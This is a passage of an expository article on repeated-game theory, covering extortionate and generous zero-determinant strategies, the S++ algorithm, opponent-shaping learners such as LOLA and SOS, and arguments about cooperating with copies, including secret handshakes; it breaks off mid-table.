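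An extortioner uses this to claim a larger share of the surplus, meaning whatever a player earns above the payoff for mutual defection. It enforces

own surplus = χ × opponent's surplus,

where χ is greater than 1. The table shows the strategy for χ = 3 in the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, where each change is 1/26 of the number in the middle column.

| Last round (extortioner's move first) | Own surplus minus 3 × opponent's | Chance of cooperating next |
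|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 2 − 6 = −4 | 1 − 4/26 = 0.85 |
| Cooperated, defected | −1 − 12 = −13 | 1 − 13/26 = 0.50 |
| Defected, cooperated | 4 + 3 = 7 | 0 + 7/26 = 0.27 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 |

The opponent's best reply is to cooperate every time. The extortioner then cooperates in 64% of rounds and averages 3.73, while the opponent averages 1.91. Their surpluses over the mutual-defection payoff of 1 are 2.73 and 0.91, a ratio of three to one. The opponent still does better than it would under mutual defection, and if it defects to hurt the extortioner, it also hurts itself.

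Press and Dyson simulated an extortioner with χ = 5 against an opponent that improved its own score in small steps. The opponent came to cooperate fully in all ten runs shown, and scored 1.59 to the extortioner's 3.94. But an opponent that realises the extortioner might change its strategy can instead refuse to cooperate, lowering both players' scores, until the extortioner reduces its demand. The game then resembles the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and both get nothing if the other rejects the offer.

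An extortioner does badly against its copy. If u and v are the two copies' surpluses, one copy enforces u = 3v and the other enforces v = 3u. Together these give u = 9u, so both surpluses are 0 and each copy earns 1. This happens because neither player ever cooperates again after both defect, as the last row of the table shows. Two copies that start by cooperating reach mutual defection after about seven rounds on average.

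*Zero-determinant strategies in iterated multi-strategy games* (2014) shows that the same approach works in other games, including Chicken. With the Chicken payoffs used here, a player can enforce a payoff twice as large as its opponent's. Against an opponent that always yields, the extortioner averages 5.71 and the opponent 2.86, so this is a milder form of bullying. But two copies of the strategy eventually crash, and then crash in every later round.

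In *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Stewart and Plotkin (2013) study the opposite kind of strategy, which accepts a larger share of the losses. A generous player keeps its own shortfall from 3, the payoff for mutual cooperation, at, say, 1.5 times its opponent's. One such strategy always cooperates after mutual cooperation. It cooperates with probability 0.4 if only the opponent defected, 0.65 if only it defected, and 0.1 if both did. When two copies play each other, each shortfall has to be 1.5 times the other, so both are 0 and each copy earns 3.

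The next table compares this generous strategy with the extortioner above and with always defecting.

| | Against a defector | Against an extortioner | Against a generous player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defector | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.57 |
| Extortioner | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.86 |
| Generous player | 0.86 | 1.29 | 3.00 |

When a generous player meets an extortioner, the generous player earns 1.29 and the extortioner earns 1.86. A player still earns more by being generous than by extorting, whichever type it faces. It gets 1.29 rather than 1 against an extortioner, and 3 rather than 1.86 against a generous player. An extortioner never earns less than its opponent, but this does not guarantee it a high payoff.

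### What evolves

The table also suggests how a population might move from defection to cooperation. A lone generous player can't invade a population of defectors, because it earns 0.86 while they earn 1. An extortioner earns the same as the defectors, so extortioners can become common by chance. Generous players can then invade, since they earn more against extortioners than extortioners earn against each other.

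Hilbe and colleagues found a similar sequence in simulations. When the only available strategies were Pavlov and always defecting, defectors dominated for long periods. Adding extortioners let the population escape defection, after which Pavlov took over. Extortion was never the most common strategy. When they allowed every strategy that remembers one round, evolution favoured extortion only in very small populations, of up to about ten players with their settings. In a group that small, a player can succeed by keeping the others' payoffs low, even if its own payoff is also low.

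Stewart and Plotkin simulated 1,000 populations of 100 players that started with extortionate strategies and could evolve only within the zero-determinant family. On average, the populations became generous. When the researchers allowed all strategies that remember one round, populations spent over 100 times longer near the most stable generous strategies than expected by chance.

These strategies aren't too generous. For selection not to favour any invader in a population of N players, the ratio of a generous player's shortfall to its opponent's must be greater than 1 and no more than

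(2N − 1)/(N + 1).

This limit is 1.97 for 100 players and approaches 2 as the population grows. The ratio of 1.5 in the example is low enough in any population of at least five. The proof assumes that differences in payoff have only a weak effect on which strategies spread.

Extortion can last if extortioners don't meet their own kind. Hilbe and colleagues simulated two separate populations, such as hosts and their microbes, where each individual plays only members of the other population. If both populations evolved at the same speed, neither could extort the other. If the microbes evolved faster, they adapted to the hosts' demands, and the hosts ended up with more than 90% of the surplus on average. As in the experiments with Bully, the player that adapts more slowly gets the larger share.

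An extortioner that can recognize its copies could also avoid the problem by cooperating with them and extorting only strangers. According to *The Art of War*, earlier work by Adami and Hintze found that zero-determinant strategies are generally unstable in evolving populations but can succeed if players can identify their opponents.

People don't always give in to extortion either. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports that people were more likely to respond as Press and Dyson predicted if they knew about their opponent and played for a long time. Even then, some never became more cooperative. They may not have noticed that cooperating would earn them more, or they may have refused to cooperate more.

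### Partners and rivals

More recent research groups strategies by the outcomes they guarantee. Murase and Baek (2020) explain in *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity* that most classic strategies are either "partners" or "rivals". A partner cooperates fully with its copy. An opponent cannot earn more against it than the payoff for mutual cooperation, and can earn that payoff only if the partner does too. A rival never earns less than its opponent. Partners correspond to what *The Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2012) calls "good" strategies.

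The table classifies five strategies in an endless Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0.

| Strategy | Two copies earn | Can an opponent earn more than it does? | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 1 each | No | Rival |
| Extortioner | 1 each | No | Rival |
| Generous player | 3 each | Yes, but never more than 3 | Partner |
| Tit-for-tat | 3 each | Only by one defection, which doesn't affect the long-run average | Both |
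| Always cooperate | 3 each | Yes, up to 5 | Neither |

Pavlov isn't a partner with these payoffs. A constant defector averages 3 against it, the same as it would get by cooperating, while Pavlov averages 0.5. Pavlov is a partner with the payoffs in the Q-learning proof by Bertrand and colleagues, because those payoffs make defecting against it unprofitable.

If future rewards count for less than present ones, no strategy can be both a partner and a rival. A partner has to cooperate from the first round, so an opponent that always defects gets ahead and stays ahead. Even in an endless game, a single mistake can disrupt cooperation between two copies of tit-for-tat. If one defects by accident, they take turns defecting and average 2.5 per round until another mistake interrupts the pattern.

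Murase and Baek searched exhaustively for strategies that are both partners and rivals. They named one of those they found CAPRI, after its five rules: cooperate, accept punishment, punish, recover, and defect otherwise. CAPRI performed very well in their evolutionary simulations under a wide range of conditions.

Other researchers have extended the theory. Glynatsi, Akin and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional cooperation with longer memory*, describe the partner strategies that react to the opponent's last n moves, and show that these can sustain cooperation even if the opponent remembers more than n moves. Dimou and McAvoy (2025), in *Expectation-enforcing strategies for repeated games*, study how far a player can enforce a relation between payoffs when players discount the future, when the relation isn't linear, and when strategies have long memories.

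No strategy seems to be best against all opponents. In *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024) ran 195 strategies through thousands of computer tournaments and found none that did well in every type of tournament.

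## Agents that switch strategies or shape how their opponent learns

If no single strategy does well against every opponent, an agent can switch between several during the game. It can also predict how its opponent learns and choose moves that steer that learning. Both methods work well against simple opponents, but two copies using the same method may each wait for the other to adapt.

### What a good learner should achieve

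In 2005, Rob Powers and Yoav Shoham proposed three criteria for a learner in repeated games. Crandall's *Towards Minimizing Disappointment in Repeated Games* (2014) restates them. Each criterion allows a small shortfall, ε.

- Targeted optimality: against any opponent from a chosen class, the learner earns within ε of the best response to that opponent's play.
- Compatibility: against its copy, it earns within ε of its payoff in some Nash equilibrium, and no other equilibrium is better for both players.
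- Safety: against anyone at all, it earns within ε of its security level, the payoff it can guarantee itself.

In Chicken with the payoffs used earlier, an agent must average about 2 to meet the safety requirement. Compatibility is a weak requirement. Two copies meet it even if one always yields and earns 2 while the other stands firm and earns 7, because no equilibrium is better for both. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two copies that always defect also meet it if we count only the equilibria of a single round. They fail if we count the equilibria of the repeated game, where patient players can sustain mutual cooperation.

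Researchers often judge learners instead by their regret, the extra payoff a player would have earned by using its best fixed strategy against the moves its opponent actually made. Like one-sided improvement, regret holds the opponent's play fixed. Crandall shows that this can be misleading, using 20 rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma against tit-for-tat. Each player gets 0.6 for mutual cooperation and 0.2 for mutual defection. If only one defects, the defector gets 1 and the other gets 0. A player that always defects averages 0.24 and has no regret, while one that always cooperates averages 0.6 but has high regret, because defecting against the same 20 cooperative moves would have earned 1 each time.

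He therefore measures "disappointment", which accounts for how the opponent would have reacted. No learner can guarantee low disappointment against an unknown opponent. For example, suppose an opponent cooperates forever if the learner's first 100 moves match a secret sequence, and otherwise defects from round 101 onwards. A strategy that happens to play the sequence earns almost 1 per round, but a learner has no way of knowing which sequence to play.

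### How S++ chooses a strategy

Crandall designed an algorithm called S++ that aims for low disappointment against the kinds of opponent it is likely to meet. It chooses among ready-made strategies, called experts, as follows:

1. Before the game, it lists outcomes the players could repeat, each consisting of one pair of moves or an alternation between two.
2. It builds leaders and followers for these outcomes. A leader plays its half of the outcome and punishes an opponent that gains by deviating, until the gain is gone. A follower plays its half without punishing. S++ also includes an expert that learns a best response to the opponent and one that plays for the security level.
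3. It gives each expert a potential, the highest payoff it can reasonably hope for. A leader's potential is what it would earn if the opponent played its best response.
4. It sets an aspiration level equal to the highest potential, and considers only experts whose potential is at least as high as the current aspiration.
5. It follows one of these experts for a few rounds. If the average payoff meets the aspiration, it keeps the expert. Otherwise it may pick another at random.
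6. It moves the aspiration towards the payoff it has just received and returns to step 3.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, this produces four leaders and eight followers. The leaders each aim for a different outcome: mutual cooperation (0.6 per round), taking turns to defect (0.5), alternating between mutual cooperation and mutual defection (0.4), or mutual defection (0.2). Some followers also accept unequal outcomes, including one in which they always cooperate while the opponent defects every other round, which gives them an average of 0.3.

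After m rounds with an average payoff of R, the aspiration α becomes

α ← λᵐα + (1 − λᵐ)R,

where λ is 0.99. The aspiration therefore moves about 1% of the way towards the latest payoffs each round. If the total payoff ever falls more than 100 below what the security level would have brought, S++ plays for its security level from then on.

### How two copies of S++ stop bullying each other

In Crandall's version of Chicken, each player gets 0.84 if both yield and 0 if they crash. If only one yields, it gets 0.33 and the other gets 1. Because successful bullying would earn 1, each copy's aspiration level starts at 1, which rules out any expert that aims for only 0.84. Both copies therefore start by trying to bully.

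Both copies earn poor payoffs, so their aspirations fall. If they crashed every round, the aspiration after n rounds would be 0.99ⁿ, which drops below 0.84 after 18 rounds. If they averaged 0.5 while trying different experts, the drop would take 39 rounds. They can consider a leader that aims for mutual yielding only after that drop. They can still choose to bully, because bullying's potential is above the aspiration. But once both copies happen to choose cooperative experts, each earns 0.84, which meets its aspiration, so neither has a reason to switch.

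S++ doesn't detect that it is facing a copy of itself. It stops bullying the copy because bullying has failed, and it keeps bullying opponents that give in. *Cooperating with machines* (Crandall, Oudah and colleagues, 2018) reports simulations of Chicken in which S++ moved from bullying to fair cooperation against its copy, learned to yield to a fixed Bully, and bullied one of the reinforcement learners into yielding.

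The rule for keeping or dropping an expert comes from an older algorithm called S. *Satisficing Multi-Agent Learning* shows that S is efficient in self-play if the game and the players' starting aspirations meet certain conditions. S++ also restricts the choice to experts with enough potential. Crandall added this restriction to S and three other algorithms for choosing among experts, and all four earned more against their own copies over ten games of 1,000 rounds. He suggests that an agent that tries every expert in turn behaves too erratically for its partner to work out its goal.

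*Learning in Repeated Games* (Ishowo-Oloko, Crandall and colleagues, 2014) compared copies of S++ with pairs of people and with copies of a standard reinforcement learner over the first 50 rounds of four games. The 58 participants were almost all graduate students and postdoctoral researchers, and their pay depended on their scores.

| Game | A good joint outcome | How copies of S++ did |
|---|---|---|
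| Prisoner's Dilemma | Both cooperate, 0.6 each | Clearly ahead of both; cooperation within 100 rounds in a separate simulation |
| Chaos, a less structured game designed for the study | Not obvious from the payoffs | Clearly ahead of both |
| Chicken | Both yield, 0.84 each | Slow start, sometimes without agreement by round 50 |
| Shapley's game | Take turns winning, 0.5 each | Payoffs rose, but with a less clear lead |

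Shapley's game is the version of rock-paper-scissors in which fictitious play never converges. Here the winner gets 1, the loser gets 0, and both get 0 in a tie. If both play at random, each averages a third of a point per round. The copies can do better by coordinating to avoid ties, but like the players in Chicken, they have to agree on who wins each round.

### S++ with people, and with messages

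Crandall and colleagues later compared 25 algorithms in two-player games where each player chooses between two moves, played for 100, 1,000 and 50,000 rounds. They used six measures of success, including average payoff, worst-case performance and survival in an evolving population. S++ came first or second on every measure at every length. Strategies similar to tit-for-tat and Pavlov did well in the Prisoner's Dilemma but poorly across the full set of games.

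Copies of S++ cooperated much more reliably with each other than with people. When S++ played people in four games, both sides cooperated in fewer than 30% of rounds. People didn't consistently cooperate with each other either.

The researchers then built a version called S#, which can send fixed phrases before each round to describe its current expert's plan, and which favours experts that fit its partner's latest proposal. In the last of three studies, 66 volunteers played Chicken, the Prisoner's Dilemma and a turn-taking game against each other and against S#. Messages doubled the rate of mutual cooperation, both between people and between people and S#. Copies of the algorithm playing each other without messages cooperated about as often as these pairs did with messages, and copies that could send messages cooperated even more consistently.

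Crandall and colleagues trace the difference to two habits. After two rounds of mutual cooperation, S# usually kept cooperating, whereas many people tried defecting, which almost always earned them less. S# also usually did what it said it would. The researchers estimate that pairs of people with both habits would have cooperated nearly as often as copies of S#. *Confronting barriers to human-robot cooperation* (2020) also notes that, without messages, S# cooperates far more with similar machines than with people.

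Copies of S++ both favour cooperation, and they also compute the same list of outcomes from the same payoff table, so a leader in one copy has a matching follower in the other. Crandall tested how much S++ depends on accurate payoffs by adding random errors to each player's estimate of the other's payoffs, in tournaments of 50 random games against a mixed field. S++ lost little, while Bully, Godfather and two algorithms modelled on Powers and Shoham's lost much more. The last two tried one strategy at a time in a fixed order, while S++ could keep returning to any of its experts.

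### Most algorithms earn less against themselves

S++ does unusually well in self-play. Zawadzki, Lipson and Leyton-Brown (2008), in *Empirically Evaluating Multiagent Learning Algorithms*, ran every pairing of 11 algorithms on 600 games of 13 types, with two to ten moves per player. Each match lasted 100,000 rounds, of which they scored the last 10,000. In self-play, the two copies had separate memories and random seeds.

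| Algorithms | Reward in self-play, compared with other matches |
|---|---|
| Fictitious play; Determined; AWESOME; Meta | Lower throughout the range of results |
| Three that follow the slope of their own payoff | Lower on average, though with fewer very low rewards |
| Two versions of minimax-Q, which prepares for the worst case | No significant difference |
| Q-learning | Higher throughout the range, with the highest self-play average of all |

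Determined is a form of Bully that always plays its part of its favourite equilibrium, so two copies with different favourites can hold out against each other forever. Meta, Powers and Shoham's own algorithm, switches between a strategy like Determined, one like fictitious play, and one that plays for the security level. AWESOME also combines an equilibrium strategy with something like fictitious play. Meta seems to have inherited the weaknesses of its components. AWESOME largely avoided them, but it too earned less against a copy of itself than against other opponents.

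Fictitious play has a different problem in the games that reward players for choosing different moves, because two copies with the same history keep choosing the same one. An algorithm played exactly the wrong move in every scored round of 440 runs. In nearly half of those runs, fictitious play, AWESOME or Meta was facing its copy in a game of this type.

Zawadzki and colleagues don't explain why Q-learning did better against itself. Their version had no memory of the previous round, so it couldn't have learned to punish defection. It explored at random early in each match, which may have helped the copies stop making identical moves.

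We can also treat the choice of algorithm as a game, where each algorithm's payoff is its average reward against the opponent's algorithm. When the researchers repeatedly resampled their results, Q-learning against itself was an equilibrium of this game in about 90% of samples. In the rest, the equilibrium was Q-learning against Determined, so only one side adapted.

### Learning with the opponent's learning in mind

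In opponent shaping, a learner calculates how its own policy will change the opponent's next update, instead of waiting to see whether the opponent gives in. The best-known algorithm for this is LOLA, which Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*.

Let x and y be the two players' adjustable numbers, such as their probabilities of cooperating, and let V₁ and V₂ be their expected payoffs. Ordinary self-play moves x along the slope ∂V₁/∂x. LOLA assumes that the opponent is about to take a step of size η along its own slope, and asks how changing x would change that step. Its update is

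change in x = δ[∂V₁/∂x + η · (∂V₁/∂y) · (∂²V₂/∂x∂y)],

where δ is the learner's own step size. The last factor measures how much a change in x alters the opponent's incentive to raise y. The factor before it measures how much the learner would benefit from a higher y.

In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the new term makes LOLA learn to defect even faster than ordinary self-play. If the learner cooperates more, its opponent has more incentive to defect, because defecting gains the opponent 2 against a cooperator but only 1 against a defector. The term equals −η(4 − x), which is always negative and so pushes the learner towards defection.

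It works differently when the learner can respond to the previous round. Suppose the opponent cooperates with probability y every round, while the learner cooperates with probability a after the opponent cooperated and b after it defected. All three probabilities start at 0.5. The table shows the slopes for the long-run average payoff, with η = 0.1.

| Learner's response | Slope of its own payoff | Shaping term | Total |
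|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate after cooperation (a) | −0.75 | +1.05 | +0.30 |
| Cooperate after defection (b) | −0.75 | −1.40 | −2.15 |

An ordinary learner would lower both probabilities and end up always defecting. LOLA raises a and lowers b, which moves it towards tit-for-tat. If it reaches tit-for-tat, the slope of the opponent's payoff becomes 3 − 2y, the same as the earlier slope for joint improvement. An opponent that maximizes only its own payoff then learns to cooperate, because the learner copies its moves.

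Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA in self-play on a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player scores −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. Each policy consisted of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the opening move and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. With exact slopes, LOLA learners averaged −1.06 per round, close to full cooperation, while ordinary learners averaged −1.98. When LOLA learners estimated the slopes from sampled games, they averaged −1.17.

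### When each learner expects the other to give way

LOLA assumes that its opponent is an ordinary learner that only reacts. This is wrong in self-play, because the copy is also trying to shape its opponent. Letcher, Foerster and colleagues (2019) found in *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* that this can leave both agents worse off than if neither had tried to shape the other.

Their example is the tandem game. Two players choose numbers x and y, and their payoffs are

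V₁ = 2x − (x + y)² and V₂ = 2y − (x + y)².

Each player is rewarded for a high number but faces a penalty that grows as the total rises. For an ordinary learner, the slope is 2 − 2(x + y), so the players stop when the total reaches 1. LOLA adds a positive term, 4η(x + y), because each learner expects that raising its own number will make the other lower its number to avoid the penalty. Both raise their numbers, neither yields as much as the other expected, and the total settles at 1/(1 − 2η). The table shows the result when η = 0.1 and the players choose equal numbers.

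| Update rule | Total, x + y | Payoff to each |
|---|---|---|
| Joint improvement | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Ordinary self-play | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| LOLA | 1.25 | −0.31 |
| Shaping with correct predictions of the other's step | 1.17 | −0.20 |

Letcher and colleagues call this arrogance, and it also happens in one round of Chicken. If both copies yield with probability p, LOLA's slope is 2 − 5p − 5η(7 − 5p).

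| Assumed step size, η | Chance that each copy yields | Payoff to each |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary self-play) | 0.40 | 2.80 |
| 0.02 | 0.29 | 2.18 |
| 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.58 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

Each copy calculates one step ahead, and with a larger η it assigns a higher probability to the other giving way. When η is large enough, both copies become Bullies and stand firm in every game.

Giving each learner an accurate model of its copy only partly solves this. In the tandem game, it reduces the loss from 0.31 to 0.20. Willi, Letcher and colleagues (2022) show in *COLA* that learners with mutually correct predictions can still miss the equilibrium in this game. Each learner correctly predicts that the other will back down slightly if pushed, so both still push.

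The 2019 paper's correction, Stable Opponent Shaping (SOS), limits the shaping instead. It starts from a rule called LookAhead, which anticipates the opponent's next step but doesn't try to influence it. In the tandem game, LookAhead stops at a total of 1, as ordinary self-play does. SOS adds LOLA's shaping term to LookAhead, multiplied by a number between 0 and 1. It lowers this number when shaping would work against LookAhead's direction, and shrinks it towards 0 as the players approach a point where both their gradients are zero.

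Letcher and colleagues prove that SOS converges to stable equilibria if it starts close enough to them, and that it avoids a class of unstable points. In their experiments it matched or outperformed LOLA, including in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where it still learned to cooperate. But SOS only removes the loss that shaping causes. In the tandem game, the copies get 0 each, although they could get 0.25 each by improving jointly.

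### Shaping without a model of the opponent's update

LOLA and SOS look only one step ahead, and they need to know the opponent's learning rule and differentiate through it. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) removes both requirements. Its method, M-FOS, treats the opponent's whole learning process as one long game. Each step of this long game is a full episode of the original game, after which the opponent updates its policy. The M-FOS agent learns by trial and error which policies lead to high rewards over many episodes, so it can accept an early loss to teach the opponent something that benefits the agent later.

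M-FOS discovered how to extort ordinary learners in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in the way Press and Dyson described. Lu and colleagues believed it was the first learning method to do so. When M-FOS agents trained against each other, they cooperated instead.

*Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi et al., 2025) shows how to assign credit correctly when the opponent learns from many games at once. Suppose the opponent updates after a batch of 16 games. A move in one game can affect only about a sixteenth of the update, but the updated policy then affects all 16 games in the next batch. A shaper that counts only the later rewards in its own game will therefore greatly underestimate the value of influencing what the opponent learns. The paper's method counts the average reward across the whole batch. It also gives each agent a long memory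 of past games, so that it can see how its opponent is changing.

Advantage Alignment takes a simpler approach. An advantage is how much better a move turns out than the policy's average in the same situation. Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2025), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, show that existing shaping methods implicitly reward a move according to

own advantage + β × (sum of own past advantages) × (other player's advantage),

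where β sets the strength of the effect and older advantages count for less. Their algorithm uses this formula directly, which avoids the second derivatives in LOLA.

For example, suppose that cooperating now has an advantage of −1 for the agent and +1.5 for the other player, and β is 1. If the agent's past advantages add up to 2, cooperating gets a credit of −1 + 2 × 1.5 = 2, so the agent becomes more likely to cooperate. If they add up to −2, the credit is −4, and the agent becomes less likely to cooperate. The agent learns to help its partner when the game has gone well for the agent, and to hurt its partner when it hasn't. This is a form of reciprocity, and nobody has to list the possible strategies in advance. Piche and colleagues adapted the method to language models.

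### Whether mutual extortion leads to cooperation

The extortioner from the previous section, which claims three times its opponent's surplus, partly explains why the same method extorts ordinary learners but cooperates with its copy. Two copies of the extortioner end up defecting forever because neither cooperates after mutual defection. Suppose each can change only that response, choosing either to keep defecting or to always cooperate after mutual defection. Their long-run average payoffs are then as follows.

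| | Other cooperates after mutual defection | Other keeps defecting |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate after mutual defection | 2.60, 2.60 | 1.66, 2.98 |
| Keep defecting | 2.98, 1.66 | 1.00, 1.00 |

Two extortioners that meet are in a game of Chicken. The one that concedes first raises its own payoff from 1 to 1.66, although its copy gains three times as much. Even if one copy cooperates after only a tenth of mutual defections, it earns 1.23, and if both do, they earn 1.73 each. Because an extortioner rewards its opponent for cooperating, mutual extortion is unstable, unlike mutual defection between two unconditional defectors.

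However, this doesn't bring the copies to full cooperation. If one copy always cooperates after mutual defection, the other does better to keep defecting and earn 2.98. To reach a stable 3 each, the copies also have to change their other responses and become something like the generous players of the previous section.

Meulemans and colleagues first trained learning-aware agents in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma against naive learners, which improve their own payoff without considering how their opponents learn. The learning-aware agents learned to extort them. When agents that had learned extortion then trained against each other, they moved towards cooperation. Each was now trying to shape an opponent that resisted, and cooperating with it gave a higher payoff than continued conflict.

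Learning-aware agents that trained only against each other from the start tended to defect, while those in mixed groups with naive learners came to cooperate. The naive learners gave the learning-aware agents a reason to learn extortion, which includes rewarding an opponent for cooperating. An agent surrounded by defectors that don't respond to rewards has little chance to discover this strategy. Extortion played a similar role in Hilbe and colleagues' simulations of evolving populations.

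These experiments divided the agents into naive learners and agents that observed them learning. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) removed this division. Its agents were sequence models, neural networks that take the history of the game so far as input and can adapt to it without changing their weights. Each agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning on its own reward, partly against other learning agents and partly against a varied set of fixed strategies. It was not told which kind of opponent it faced.

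To do well against such a mixture, an agent has to infer its opponent's strategy during the game and respond to it. But an agent that adapts quickly can be extorted, just like a naive learner, because an opponent can teach it during the game that cooperating brings more reward. Weis and colleagues confirmed this by training new agents against a fixed copy of an adaptive one, which the new agents learned to extort. When two extortionate agents then trained against each other, they moved towards cooperation. In the full mixture, agents learned to cooperate without anyone arranging these stages.

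The researchers also removed parts of the setup to see which ones the result depended on. Agents ended up defecting if they trained only against other learning agents, or if they were told which opponent they faced and so no longer had to work it out from the opponent's moves. These results support the claim that extortion can lead to cooperation, but only for agents that have practiced against opponents other than their own copies.

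## How agents recognise a copy, and what follows if they do

The methods described so far don't require an agent to know that its opponent is a copy. S++ and Godfather, for example, use later rounds to reward or punish the opponent. That isn't possible in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the standard advice is to defect. But some philosophers and game theorists argue that a player should cooperate even then if it knows that its opponent is just like itself.

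### The argument from identical choices

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) traces the argument to Anatol Rapoport in the 1960s. The argument is that two rational players who face the same problem with the same information will reach the same answer, so they will either both cooperate or both defect. With the payoffs used earlier, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, so both do better by cooperating.

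The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter (1985) called this reasoning "superrationality" and tested it on 20 friends. Each chose a single move to play against all the others, for the same payoffs in dollars. The six who cooperated earned $15 each, and the 14 who defected earned $43 each. If all 20 had cooperated, each would have earned $57.

The argument is easiest to accept for an exact copy that runs the same deterministic program on the same input, because the two can't make different moves. It also extends to imperfect copies. Suppose the other player makes the same choice as the agent with probability q, whichever choice that is. The agent can then expect

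- 3q + 0(1 − q) = 3q if it cooperates
- 1q + 5(1 − q) = 5 − 4q if it defects.

Cooperating is better if 3q > 5 − 4q, which means that q must exceed 5/7, or about 71%.

| Chance of the same choice, q | Expected payoff from cooperating | Expected payoff from defecting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.50 | 3.00 |
| 5/7 | 2.14 | 2.14 |
| 0.90 | 2.70 | 1.40 |
| 1.00 | 3.00 | 1.00 |

Philosophers call this evidential decision theory. The agent judges each choice by what it would expect to happen if it learned it had made that choice. The threshold for q depends on the payoffs. It is only 5/9 in the game Bertrand and colleagues used for their Q-learning proof, where defecting gains little.

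An opponent may also match one move more reliably than the other. If it matches cooperation with probability a and defection with probability b, cooperating is better when 3a + 4b > 5. An opponent that always defects never matches cooperation (a = 0) and always matches defection (b = 1), so the sum is 4 and the agent should defect.

The philosopher David Lewis connected this argument to Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about prediction. A player can take only an opaque box, or take both it and a transparent box containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put $1 million in the opaque box if it expected the player to take only that box; otherwise the box is empty. Whatever the predictor did, taking both boxes brings $1,000 more than taking only the opaque one, yet players who take only the opaque box usually leave with $1 million.

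Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, rewrote the Prisoner's Dilemma in these terms. Each prisoner can take $1,000, and gets $1 million if the other prisoner leaves their own $1,000 untouched. One way to predict a person's choice is to build a replica, put it in the same situation and watch what it does. Another person in the same situation is a rough replica, so each prisoner serves as the predictor for the other. The replica can be very rough. Evidential reasoning favours leaving the $1,000 if

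q × 1,000,000 > (1 − q) × 1,000,000 + 1,000,

so the choices only have to match with a probability above 0.5005. Not everyone accepts that the two puzzles are the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* cites Hurley and Bermúdez as arguing that they differ significantly.

### The causal reply and Binmore's objection

Lewis thought that a prisoner should defect however alike the two prisoners are, because neither one's choice affects the other's and defecting earns more whatever the other does. This is the reasoning of causal decision theory, which counts only what a choice causes. The evidential view has a counterpart in learning called joint improvement, in which an agent is trained as if its copy will make the same change.

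One answer is to compare results. An evidential reasoner and its copy earn 3 each, while a causal reasoner and its copy earn 1 each. Lewis, in *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, considers the same comparison in Newcomb's problem and replies that the player never had a choice between taking the million and leaving it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a causal reasoner can point out that each cooperator would have earned 5 instead of 3 by defecting against the same opponent. Both comparisons are correct, but the first assumes that copies choose alike and the second holds the opponent's choice fixed, so they can't settle the dispute.

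Leslie (1991) instead questions whether the lack of causation matters. He imagines a double in the other half of the universe who is certain to throw a stone if he throws one. He describes throwing his own stone as "quasi-causing" the double's throw. This isn't true causation, but he thinks it's just as good for ensuring that something gets done. A causal reasoner would probably reply that throwing the stone only reveals what the double was going to do anyway.

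The disagreement disappears if one programmer chooses the policy for both copies. The programmer causes both moves, so both theories recommend a policy that cooperates with its copy. If two programmers each choose a policy for their own agent, they are playing an ordinary game with each other, and researchers can study its equilibria without deciding which theory is right. Much of the research on recognising copies takes this approach.

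The game theorist Ken Binmore objects to the assumption, made earlier in the argument, that rational players must choose alike. To find out which move is rational, a player has to consider what would happen if it made each one, including the irrational one. If defecting is rational, a player who considers cooperating is considering a mistake, and it has no reason to expect the other player to make the same mistake just because both are rational.

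Two runs of one deterministic program match because they share a mechanism, so they match in their mistakes too. Lewis makes a similar point in a footnote, that two prisoners may be alike because they are prone to the same kinds of irrationality. But two strangers who know only that both are rational have no such reason to expect their mistakes to match.

Binmore also thought that a player has to be able to cope with opponents who reason differently. In a passage that Barasz and colleagues quote, he compares a player who can't to a bridge expert who keeps losing and insists that he would have won if his opponents had played correctly. An agent can meet this objection by cooperating with its copies and defecting against everyone else, but then it has to recognise which opponents are copies.

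### Secret handshakes

In 1990 the economist Arthur Robson described how a signal, which he called a "secret handshake", could let cooperators find each other in a population of defectors. A new type that sends a signal nobody else uses can cooperate with anyone who sends it and defect against everyone else. It earns 1 against defectors, as they do against each other, but 3 against its own kind, so it spreads.

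Problems arise when an impostor sends the signal and then defects. The table shows what the player on the left earns in a single round.

| | Against a handshaker | Against an impostor | Against a defector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handshaker | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Impostor | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Defector | 1 | 1 | 1 |

An impostor never earns less than a handshaker, and it earns more whenever it meets a handshaker or another impostor. Impostors therefore replace handshakers, and soon everyone defects again until a new type arrives with a different signal. In the assurance game, where the best reply to cooperation is to cooperate, an impostor gains nothing by defecting, so the handshake can lead to lasting cooperation.

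In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, players can use their opening moves to signal that they are copies, and stop cooperating if the opponent turns out to be an impostor. A program called Collective Strategy cooperates in the first round and defects in the second. If its opponent does the same, it cooperates until the opponent defects again, and then always defects. It also always defects against an opponent that opens differently. The table shows the total scores in a game of 200 rounds.

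| Opponent | Collective Strategy scores | Opponent scores |
|---|---|---|
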